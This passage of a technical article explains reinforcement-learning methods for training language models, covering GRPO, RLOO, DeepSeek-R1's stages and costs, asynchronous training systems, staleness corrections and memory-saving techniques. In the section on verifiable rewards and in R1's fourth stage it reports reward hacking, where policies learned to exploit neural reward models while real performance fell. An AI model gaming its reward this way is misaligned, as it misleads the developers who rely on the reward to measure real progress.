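With two correct answers out of eight, a correct one gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Lambert explains that leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Including it would make little practical difference, because the advantages above are just 8/7 of those from subtracting the average of all eight. Lambert sees the main differences between RLOO and GRPO as how they apply the drift penalty and whether they clip.

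RLOO also outperformed DPO and a form of rejection sampling in these tests. Its margin over PPO is somewhat uncertain, since DeepSeek's experience with λ shows that one unsuitable setting can make PPO look much worse than it is. But RLOO was at least competitive with no critic and few settings, and a small research group could run it.

### Rewards that a program can check

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO, which has no critic, but still trained a reward model to score every answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, nonetheless describes GRPO as a method that needs no reward model. Developers could drop the reward model only by choosing tasks whose answers a program could check.

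*Tulu 3* (November 2024), a paper on a family of open models, named this approach "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" and made it the last stage of training, after SFT and preference tuning. DeepSeek applied it on a much larger scale. For the reasoning part of R1's training, it assembled 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and at least 17,000 programming tasks.

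Automatic checking removed the need for human comparisons and for a forward pass through a reward model for every answer. It also avoided most of the overoptimisation that had limited earlier runs. *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because the policy learned to exploit them in long runs and retraining them took more computing. When DeepSeek trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on programming contests fell.

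Many recipes for training reasoning models also switch off the drift penalty, as Lambert notes, so they don't need the reference model either. This leaves only the policy in memory and cuts the total from 140 GB to 112 GB, the same as plain fine-tuning.

Automatic checking also takes preparation and time. Somebody has to find questions with reliable answers, and DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. It also collected 7,655 contest programming problems whose official tests were not public. An earlier model wrote programs to generate test cases for these problems, and DeepSeek discarded the cases that correct submissions failed and kept the ones that faulty submissions failed. Running tests is slow but needs no GPU memory, so DeepSeek's system ran them while the GPUs did other work.

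### Questions that are too easy or too hard

When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the computing that went into them is wasted.

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of 16 answers, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is negligible when each answer has a probability p = 0.5 of being correct. It is 44% when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 85% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Such groups therefore become more common during a successful run, because the policy learns to answer more questions correctly on every attempt.

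The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), which requires every group in the batch to contain at least one correct and one wrong answer. The system discards groups that fail this test and draws new questions until the batch is full (*Reinforce-Ada*, 2025). *Writing-Zero* (2025) calls dynamic sampling the most important of *DAPO*'s four changes to GRPO.

Dynamic sampling gives each update a full batch of useful answers, but the computing used to generate the discarded ones is lost. With questions at p = 0.05, the system must generate 1.8 groups for each one it keeps, and at p = 0.01 it must generate 6.7. Generation is usually the slowest part of a step, so the extra sampling can outweigh the benefit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports one such case, where dynamic sampling used substantially more computing and improved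 the training objective but not the accuracy. The paper's explanation, that filtering can remove the correct answers to a question and leave the worse ones, does not seem to fit *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or drops all the answers to a question together.

*Reinforce-Ada* objects that dynamic sampling throws away the hard questions from which the policy has most to learn, because a question that the policy rarely solves usually produces a group of answers that are all wrong. It proposes choosing the number of answers to sample separately for each question instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives more weight to the rare correct answers on hard questions, a change of fewer than 30 lines of code.

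Other options use less compute. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt each mathematics question five times before training, and kept only the questions it answered correctly one to four times. This filtering is done only once. If the answers in a group were still all right or all wrong during training, the researchers left the group out of the update without replacing it, which made the batch smaller but required no extra generation.

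### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training as large-scale RL that teaches the model to use a chain of thought, but gives few other details. It includes a chart in which the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students, rises smoothly with training compute plotted on a logarithmic scale.

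On such a chart, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 unit to 10 adds 15 points, the next 15 points take 90 more units, and the 15 after that take 900 more. Steady progress therefore quickly becomes expensive, though a developer near the left of the chart can still make large gains for little money.

On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. People preferred the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not on some tasks that mainly involved writing.

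OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. Its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* says the company had "pushed an additional order of magnitude" in training compute while scaling up RL. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examines a chart from the launch that shows the final o3 with ten times o1's training compute. The chart almost certainly counts only the RL stage. Its first o1 point has 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores about 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if that compute also had to cover pretraining.

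OpenAI gave no absolute figure for either model, so the tenfold increase does not show how much it spent. A remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that the starting amount was small. In January 2025 he wrote that all companies were still spending little on this stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described two models. It trained the first, R1-Zero, as an experiment in using RL alone, without SFT. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the equally weighted sum of a score for a correct answer and a score for following this format.

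Each update used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. To save time, the system generated 8,192 answers at once and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed 15 times before it was trained on the last batch. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates in total and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, because a fixed reference would have held the policy too close to its starting point over such a long run. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that, and both accuracy and answer length jumped when the limit rose.

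*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work, but its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 updates.

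These results depended on a strong base model. DeepSeek says that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some web pages in its pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers later disputed how much of R1-Zero's ability RL created and how much it drew out of the base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

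R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. It was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. It took correct solutions by R1-Zero, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, had people check the results, and fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand of them.
2. It ran RL on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This slightly lowered performance but made the answers easier to read.
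3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on all of them.
4. It ran a second round of RL for 1,700 updates. Reward models for helpfulness and safety took part only in the last 400, because more than that risked teaching the policy to exploit them.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The last column shows AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often another model picks the tested model's answers to general instructions over a fixed set of alternatives.

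| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 (SFT) | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 (RL) | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 (SFT) | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| After stage 4 (RL): R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, which put it about level with the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for the full version of o1. The four stages improved programming and general usefulness much more. The first round of fine-tuning lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples, and RL recovered most of the loss. Stage 3 started again from V3-Base and used no RL of its own, but by imitating answers from the RL-trained model it reached a slightly higher AIME score than R1-Zero. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train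 several smaller distilled models.

In the second stage, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, whereas 0.2 is common in PPO. The lower limit, 1 − ε, is then negative and can never apply, since a ratio of probabilities is always positive. The upper limit takes effect only when a token with a positive advantage has become 11 times as likely. DeepSeek found that lower values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

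### What R1 cost

The January 2025 version of the paper did not give a cost. DeepSeek published one in September 2025, in the supplementary material to the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. For comparison, the last row shows the training of DeepSeek-V3, as reported in Willison's *DeepSeek v3*.

| | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
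| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The 147,000 hours are about 5% of the hours spent on V3, most of which went into pretraining. R1 needed that base model, so its full training cost was nearer $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes this clear, but much of the coverage did not. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compares the $294,000 with the far higher figures reported for American rivals. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compares it with the "much more" than $100 million that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given for training the company's foundation models, a figure that includes pretraining, which DeepSeek's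 does not. The TechSpot article also says that the training took 80 hours on 512 chips, but at $2 an hour that comes to $82,000, which covers only the R1 row.

The $294,000 also excludes salaries and research. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 processors, and does not give a figure for that work. In the Olmo 3 project, experiments and failed attempts took more than 90% of the computing used for RL. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, its research on R1 used well over a million GPU-hours, but the published numbers are not enough to check this.

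Outside estimates had been too high. Before the disclosure, Epoch AI put R1's RL training at about $1 million, 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens. An H800 running constantly at its 16-bit peak would need about 169,000 hours to do that much computation, which is more than the total GPU hours disclosed. R1-Zero's settings also limit its output to about 211 billion tokens, a total it would have reached only if every answer had run to the length limit. In that case, the 2N and 6N rules imply a utilisation of 17%. Most answers were far shorter, so actual utilisation was probably well below 17%, in line with other RL runs.

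### When a critic is worth its cost

By 2025 most open-source projects had followed DeepSeek and abandoned the critic. This saves computing on every token, but the policy may need more answers to learn the same thing. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI studied the trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs. Only 96 of these involved language models. The rest trained small networks to control a simulated pendulum or a running robot called HalfCheetah, where the researchers could measure the true gradient directly.

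They compared the direction of each update with the direction that would improve the policy fastest. A cosine of 1 means that the two are identical, and 0 means that the update is no better than a random one. The average cosine is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of answers in the batch and ν measures the noise. The constant c measures how well the method's average update points in the right direction, and a larger batch cannot improve c. A critic lowers ν, but its mistakes lower c.

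For HalfCheetah with 200 actions per attempt, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation had a ν of about 4,000 and has a c of 1. Its cosine is therefore 0.45 with 1,024 attempts per update and 0.97 with 65,536. Suppose PPO's critic cut ν to 1,000 but reduced c to 0.8. PPO's cosines would then be 0.57 and 0.79, and it would have a higher cosine than GRPO only with fewer than about 4,300 attempts per update.

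The language models followed this pattern. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model as an agent that carries out tasks in a computer terminal in up to 64 turns. The table gives average test scores. The PPO scores come from the best version they tried at each batch size.

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | Best PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
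| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal tasks | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Terminal tasks | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| Terminal tasks | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

PPO's performance also depended on how much it relied on its critic. In mathematics, with 1,024 answers per update, the version that relied on it most scored two points below GRPO, while the versions that relied on it less tied with GRPO. DeepSeek had seen a similar effect when it raised λ from 0.95 to 1.0, which reduces PPO's reliance on the critic.

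With few answers per update, the critic saved more computing than it used. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 hours of preparatory training for the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this one run brings PPO to 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 answers per update, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18 to 29% less computing. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's hours on these tasks, so training a second network of similar size should add roughly a fifth to the total, which is about in line with that saving.

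The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a model close to R1's size. Still, they suggest that DeepSeek lost little in mathematics by dropping the critic, because its batches of 512 and 1,024 answers fall in or near the range where GRPO matched training with a critic. The case for a critic is stronger for agents that work through long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute and GRPO needed larger batches to match it. A critic saves the most GPU-hours for teams with small budgets, but they are also the least likely to have the memory to train one.

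## Since 2025: training systems that waste less computing time and memory

Dropping the critic and the reward model left fewer networks in memory, but synchronous systems still had to wait for the last answer in a batch to finish before updating the model. The delay hardly mattered when answers were a few dozen tokens long, but it became one of the largest sources of waste with reasoning models, whose answers are much longer. Since 2025, developers have rebuilt their training systems to avoid this wait.

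### Waiting for the longest answer

Suppose the answers in a batch average 8,000 tokens and the longest is 32,000. Each answer takes one place in a GPU's batch, and that place stays empty after the answer ends until the longest one finishes. On average, a place is used for 8,000 of the 32,000 token steps, so about three quarters of the generating capacity is idle. The loss in hours is somewhat smaller because each step takes less time when the GPU has fewer caches to read.

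Some batches are much more uneven. The conference slides for *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) give the example of a batch of ten-minute answers held up by one that takes two hours. *AReaL* presents a training system designed to avoid such delays.

Spreading a batch of answers over more GPUs saves little time when each GPU already has few to generate. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured how fast an H100 generates text with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found that its output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to about 128. Below that number, a GPU with half as many answers takes nearly as long to finish them.

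The usual workaround is to split one very large batch into several updates, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, but the later updates then train on answers from an older version of the model. In Piché and colleagues' experiments, synchronous training worked with up to 32 updates per round of generation but diverged with 64.

### Carrying unfinished answers over

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, kept the synchronous loop for its Kimi k1.5 model but stopped waiting for the longest answers. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this technique partial rollouts in *Kimi k1.5*. Each round of generation has a token budget. When an answer exceeds it, the system saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next round. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, an answer of 32,000 takes four rounds, without delaying the short answers in each round. Training updates the model between rounds, so four successive versions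 each write a quarter of the answer.

Resuming an answer usually means rebuilding its KV cache. This is fairly quick, because the GPU can process all the existing tokens in parallel. Tasks that involve software are harder to resume. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) used partial rollouts to train a model to repair programs. A resumed attempt started from files that an earlier version of the policy had half edited, and the current version might never have made those edits. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate.

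### Generating and training at the same time

A more thorough remedy is to run the two jobs on separate processors. In the simplest version, one group of GPUs generates the next batch while the other trains on the current one. The shorter job then adds no time, but training on a batch still can't start until its longest answer is finished.

AReaL generates answers continuously instead of in fixed batches. When an answer ends, the GPU immediately starts another, so its batch stays full. Finished answers go into a buffer, and the trainer updates the model whenever the buffer holds enough. After each update, the system interrupts the generators, loads the new weights, recomputes the caches of the unfinished answers and continues from the same token. Fu and colleagues found that interrupting answers, instead of letting them finish first, raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter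 model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

After every update, PipelineRL also sends new weights to the generators in the middle of their answers, but it keeps the old caches. The next token depends partly on intermediate results that older weights produced. Piché and colleagues compared the resulting text with what the newest weights alone would produce. The difference was only slightly larger with the old caches than with recomputed ones, so they kept the old caches to save time. Chen and colleagues describe PipelineRL's approach as the standard one in open-source RL training by mid-2026.

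Piché and colleagues calculated where the gain comes from, using 128 H100s and answers whose lengths were spread evenly between one token and the maximum. If all 128 GPUs start a batch together and wait for it to finish, they generate 18.3 tokens per unit of time. If 44 GPUs generate continuously with full batches, they generate 16.9, and the other 84 are free to train. The synchronous system has to stop generating while it trains, which lowers its overall rate to 10.7 tokens per unit of time, so the continuous system is 1.57 times as fast.

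Neither idea was new in 2025. Systems that learned to play video games had separated acting from learning by 2018, and one published in 2019 changed the policy's weights in the middle of a game.

### Measured speedups

Fu and colleagues trained four models to compare AReaL with synchronous training on the same number of H800 GPUs. The baselines were AReaL's own synchronous mode and verl, a widely used open-source system. The table gives training time in hours.

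| Model and task | GPUs | AReaL, synchronous | verl | AReaL, asynchronous | Speedup over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 128 | 41.0 | 33.6 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 192 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| 14 billion, programming | 256 | 48.8 | 44.4 | 21.9 | 2.0 |
| 32 billion, programming | 384 | 51.1 | 46.4 | 31.1 | 1.5 |

The paper's largest reported speedup, 2.77 times, comes from the smallest model and is measured against AReaL's synchronous mode, which was slower than verl in every case. A speedup of 1.5 to 2.3 times is a fairer summary, and the largest model had the smallest gain. Test scores were about the same with synchronous and asynchronous training. On AIME 2024, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.0% with synchronous training and 63.1% with asynchronous.

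PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a synchronous system when training a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s. This comparison is less reliable than a direct measurement because Piché and colleagues ran the synchronous system on fewer GPUs and estimated how long it would have taken on 128. For a given number of rollouts, PipelineRL's reward matched that of synchronous runs with 8 or 16 updates per round, so the faster system did not learn less from each rollout.

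A system that generates twice as many tokens per hour saves no time if the model needs twice as many to learn the same thing. Researchers should check for this more often. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient and found that only 12 reported reductions in both the resources used to run rollouts and the number of rollouts needed for learning. Published speedups can't simply be multiplied together, since two methods may remove the same idle time.

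Piché and colleagues expect little benefit when answers are all about the same length, or when a few GPUs have so many answers to generate that their batches stay full anyway.

### Dividing the processors

When generation and training run on separate GPUs, each needs the right number. The trainer has to wait if generation is too slow, and finished rollouts pile up and go out of date if it is too fast. In a balanced system, each job's share of the GPUs matches its share of the GPU-hours. The worked example in the first section took 1,840 GPU-hours for generation and 920 for updates, so two thirds of the GPUs would go to generation.

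Fu and colleagues used three quarters of their GPUs for generation, after finding that this was faster than an even split between generation and training. Piché and colleagues used 48 GPUs for generation and 80 for training. The best division depends on the length of the answers and on how well generation and training each use their GPUs.

The division also affects how old the rollouts are. In PipelineRL, the greatest possible lag between the start of an answer and its use in training is roughly

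g_max = ⌈ t_gen / t_train ⌉

Here t_gen is the time needed to generate the longest answer, t_train is the time between updates, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the longest answer takes 20 minutes and the trainer makes an update every two minutes, the oldest tokens can lag by 10 updates. Moving GPUs from generation to training increases this lag because it shortens t_train and also lengthens t_gen, since the remaining generators need larger batches to keep up.

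Asynchronous systems can still be badly out of balance. Chen and colleagues used open-source software to train large models on programming tasks and measured how long the trainer waited for rollouts.

| Model | Generating GPUs | Training GPUs | Share of time the trainer waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, first run | 192 | 64 | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, second run | 64 | 32 | 60% |
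| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 24 | 32 to 48 | 30 to 60% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% |

In the first run, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded the unfinished ones once a batch was full. This kept the slowest rollouts from delaying the trainer, but it discarded 60% of them overall. Because the discarded rollouts are mostly long, this method could also bias the model towards short answers.

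In the GLM-5 run, by contrast, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so the advantages in those groups of attempts were all zero. After the system filtered these groups out, the trainer could have used rollouts five times as fast as they arrived. Harder problems would have helped more than dividing the GPUs differently. The average number of tool calls per attempt also rose from 20 to 51 during training, so a division of GPUs that suits the start of a run may not suit the end.

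### Staleness

The price of all this overlap is staleness, the number of updates the policy has received since the version that produced a rollout. AReaL lets the developer set a limit, η. Before it starts a new answer, the system checks that

⌊ (N − 1) / B ⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of answers started so far, including the new one, B is the number used in each training step, and i is the current version of the policy. With B at 512, i at 10 and η at 4, the generators can start answers up to number 7,680 and must then wait for the next version. With η at 0, the system becomes synchronous.

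Ordinary PPO handles stale answers poorly because it clips according to how far the policy has moved from the version that generated the answer. Suppose that version gave a token a probability of 0.10. With ε at 0.2, the upper limit is 0.12. If updates on other rollouts have since raised the probability to 0.15 and the advantage is positive, the token contributes no gradient, even though the policy has not learned from this answer.

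AReaL uses a variant, decoupled PPO, that measures the movement from a recent version instead:

L(θ) = E[ (π_prox / π_behav) · min( uₜAₜ , clip(uₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ], where uₜ = π_θ / π_prox

π_behav is the version that generated the token, π_prox is the policy just before the current training step, and π_θ is the policy in training. The limit for the token in the example becomes 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18, so the token can contribute. The factor in front, here 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5, corrects for how often each version would have chosen the token. It can differ from token to token, which allows several versions to write parts of the same answer.

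Fu and colleagues tested both forms of PPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They counted staleness in training steps, each containing several small updates. The table gives scores on AIME 2024.

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

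The 23.3 probably comes from one unstable run, since ordinary PPO did better with older data. With the correction, allowing data up to 8 steps old lowered the score on this test by at most one point, while setting no limit lowered it by five.

The maximum lag exaggerates how stale PipelineRL's data is. Some tokens in Piché and colleagues' run were more than 50,000 rollouts old, or about 49 updates. But those were the earliest tokens of long answers, and the tokens near the end came from nearly current weights. They therefore also measured the effective sample size:

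ESS = ( Σ wᵢ )² / ( n Σ wᵢ² )

Here n is the number of samples and wᵢ is the ratio of a sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. If all the ratios are 1, the ESS is 1. If half are 1.5 and half are 0.5, it is 0.8, and 100 samples are about as useful as 80 fresh ones. By this measure, PipelineRL's data was about as fresh as that of a synchronous system making eight updates per round.

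### INTELLECT-2: generation on scattered machines

If the policy can learn from answers that are a few steps old, the generators don't need a fast connection to the trainer. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this to train a 32-billion-parameter model with help from volunteers' computers around the world. Their company, Prime Intellect, ran the updates on its own cluster, while anyone with a suitable GPU could join and generate rollouts.

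In an initial test of delay on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reward rose just as fast with rollouts up to four steps old as with synchronous training, though the context was limited to 2,048 tokens.

In the main run, sending 62 gigabytes of new weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, and the volunteers took another 29 minutes to return enough verified rollouts for a batch. The training cluster needed about 21 minutes per step, so this 43-minute round trip lasted about two steps. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore trained on rollouts from two steps earlier, which kept the cluster busy almost all the time. Each step contained eight updates, so the rollouts were many more than two updates old.

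A volunteer paid for rollouts could save money by running a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy questions. To prevent this, the software assigned the questions, and the volunteers' machines recorded a compact fingerprint of the network's internal state every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. To check the fingerprints, a trusted machine could recompute these states from the finished text in one parallel pass, up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The system also rejected answers that ended at an implausible point and expelled machines that failed the checks.

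Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used more than four times as much computing as training. By the 2N and 6N rules, they would have generated at least 12 tokens for every token used in an update. Their system discarded many rollouts from questions that were too easy or too hard, but the ratio is so high that it may reflect the capacity of the machines rather than the arithmetic they performed.

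The finished model scored only slightly higher than QwQ-32B, the model it started from, on AIME 2024 (78.8% versus 76.6%) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (67.8% versus 66.1%). It scored lower on a test of following instructions (81.5% versus 83.4%). QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL, which left less to gain. The experiment is better evidence that distributed generation works than that it is an efficient way to improve a model.

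### When the generating and training software disagree

Besides staleness, differences in software can make the policy that writes an answer differ from the policy that learns from it. Generators usually run software designed for serving models to users, such as vLLM, while trainers run software designed for computing gradients. The two can add the same numbers in a different order or round them differently. As Gholipour and colleagues point out, they may then give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical.

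Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities reported by vLLM too unstable to use, so they recomputed them with the training software. The update then uses consistent probabilities, but vLLM still sampled the tokens from a slightly different distribution.

In principle, importance sampling corrects both staleness and software differences exactly. It multiplies each answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the policy in training, π, to its probability under the generator, μ:

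w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The weight w is lower for answers that the generator writes too often and higher for those it writes too rarely. But w is a product of ratios over every token, so small differences compound. If the ratio is 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens, the weight is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. If it is 0.999, the weight is about 0.00005. A 0.1% difference per token is therefore enough to make one answer outweigh the rest of the batch.

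In practice the ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but w still varies widely. If their logarithms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, a typical error of 2% per token, then over 10,000 tokens the logarithm of w has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. If w follows a log-normal distribution, the expected effective sample size is about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the batch, so 512 answers are equivalent to about nine.

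Truncated importance sampling accepts a small systematic error in return for much less noise. It is commonly applied token by token, with an upper limit c:

wₜ = min( c , π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ) )

A ratio of 1.001 now changes one token's contribution by a tenth of a percent, however long the answer is. Piché and colleagues cap the weight at c = 5, so a token that is 30 times as likely under the trainer's model as under the generator's gets a weight of 5. The correction is incomplete because it ignores how earlier tokens affect which texts the generator reaches.

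PPO and GRPO need a similar limit. Their clipping leaves the ratio unbounded when the advantage is negative and the token has become more likely, so a ratio of 100 produces a very large update. Jaghouar and colleagues traced many of the spikes in their training to such tokens. Capping the ratio at 4 in these cases made training much more stable.

Routing replay deals with a problem specific to models that use only part of their network for each token. A small component called a router scores many sub-networks, or experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.2501 and 0.2500, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. The trainer then computes the token's probability with different parameters from those the generator used, and the result may be far from the generator's. With routing replay, the generator records its choice of experts and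 the trainer uses the same ones. For a hypothetical model that chooses eight experts per layer in 60 layers, at one byte per choice, the records take up 3.8 megabytes for an answer of 8,000 tokens and about 2 gigabytes for a batch of 512 such answers.

Lambert lists score centering as another recent response. The score is the term ∇ log π in the policy gradient. It averages to zero at every position when tokens come from the policy itself, but not when they come from a different distribution. Suppose the policy gives tokens A and B a 50% chance each, but the generator picks A 52% of the time. The score for A's logit, the network's raw output for A, is +0.5 when A appears and −0.5 when B does, so it averages 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02. The updates will then slowly favour A even if both tokens lead to equally good answers with the same positive advantage.

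Score centering subtracts this average, which removes the drift without using a ratio that could become very large. Computing the exact average requires the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Lambert mentions two approximations that need fewer probabilities, one based on the most likely tokens and the other on a sample of tokens.

### Lower precision and low-rank adapters

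Many developers deliberately make the generator less exact to save time and memory. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the amount of data a GPU must read for every token. Reading the ten billion weights in the first section's example would take about 3 milliseconds instead of 6. Chen and colleagues describe 8-bit generation with 16-bit training as a common set-up and used it in three of their four runs.

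Storing the weights at lower precision also leaves more memory for KV caches, which allows larger batches. One of those runs generated text with a 235-billion-parameter model on groups of eight H200 GPUs. Each group has 1,128 GB of memory. The weights take 470 GB at 16 bits and 235 GB at 8 bits, so 8-bit weights leave about a third more memory for everything else. But rounding the weights increases the mismatch between generator and trainer, which makes the corrections above more necessary.

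Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the memory that the optimiser needs by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B and A together have 262,000, or 1.6% as many. This cuts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model from 112 GB to about 16 GB. The trainer also has much less to send to the generators after each update.

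The American company Thinking Machines reported in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA matched full training in its RL experiments, even at a rank of 1, where LoRA trains the fewest parameters.

### PocketRL: training on one consumer GPU

Chung and Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, wanted to keep every weight trainable, because LoRA confines the total change in each matrix to a low rank. Their system, released in November 2026, compresses the gradient and the optimiser's data instead. It cuts the memory that training a 7-billion-parameter model permanently occupies from 113 GiB to 18 GiB, a saving of 84%. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

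| | Standard training | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights for generation | 14.2 GiB | shared with training |
| 16-bit weights for training | 14.2 GiB | 14.2 GiB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 28.4 GiB | none |
| Rounding remainders | none | 3.0 GiB |
| Optimiser | 56.7 GiB | 0.6 GiB |

PocketRL saves memory in the optimiser by storing each matrix's gradient along only 128 directions, which it finds from a sample of the layer's inputs. It then converts the result back into an update of the full matrix. This works because the gradient is a sum over tokens of the layer's inputs, each multiplied by an error signal. The inputs tend to lie along a few directions, so the gradient does too. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method kept 45% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 7% for 128 random directions. Using random directions lowered the model's accuracy on MATH-500,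 a set of 500 competition problems, from 68.2% to 55.4%.

PocketRL also does without the 32-bit copy of the weights, which normally prevents small updates from being lost. Near 0.02, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.00012 apart. RL often changes a weight by around 0.000001 at a time, so rounding the result to the nearest 16-bit number would restore the old value. PocketRL keeps a 4-bit remainder for each weight, which counts sixteenths of the gap. An update of 0.000001 is 13% of a sixteenth, so the software increases the count by one with a probability of 13%, and small updates add up correctly on average. Without the remainder, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 60.9%.

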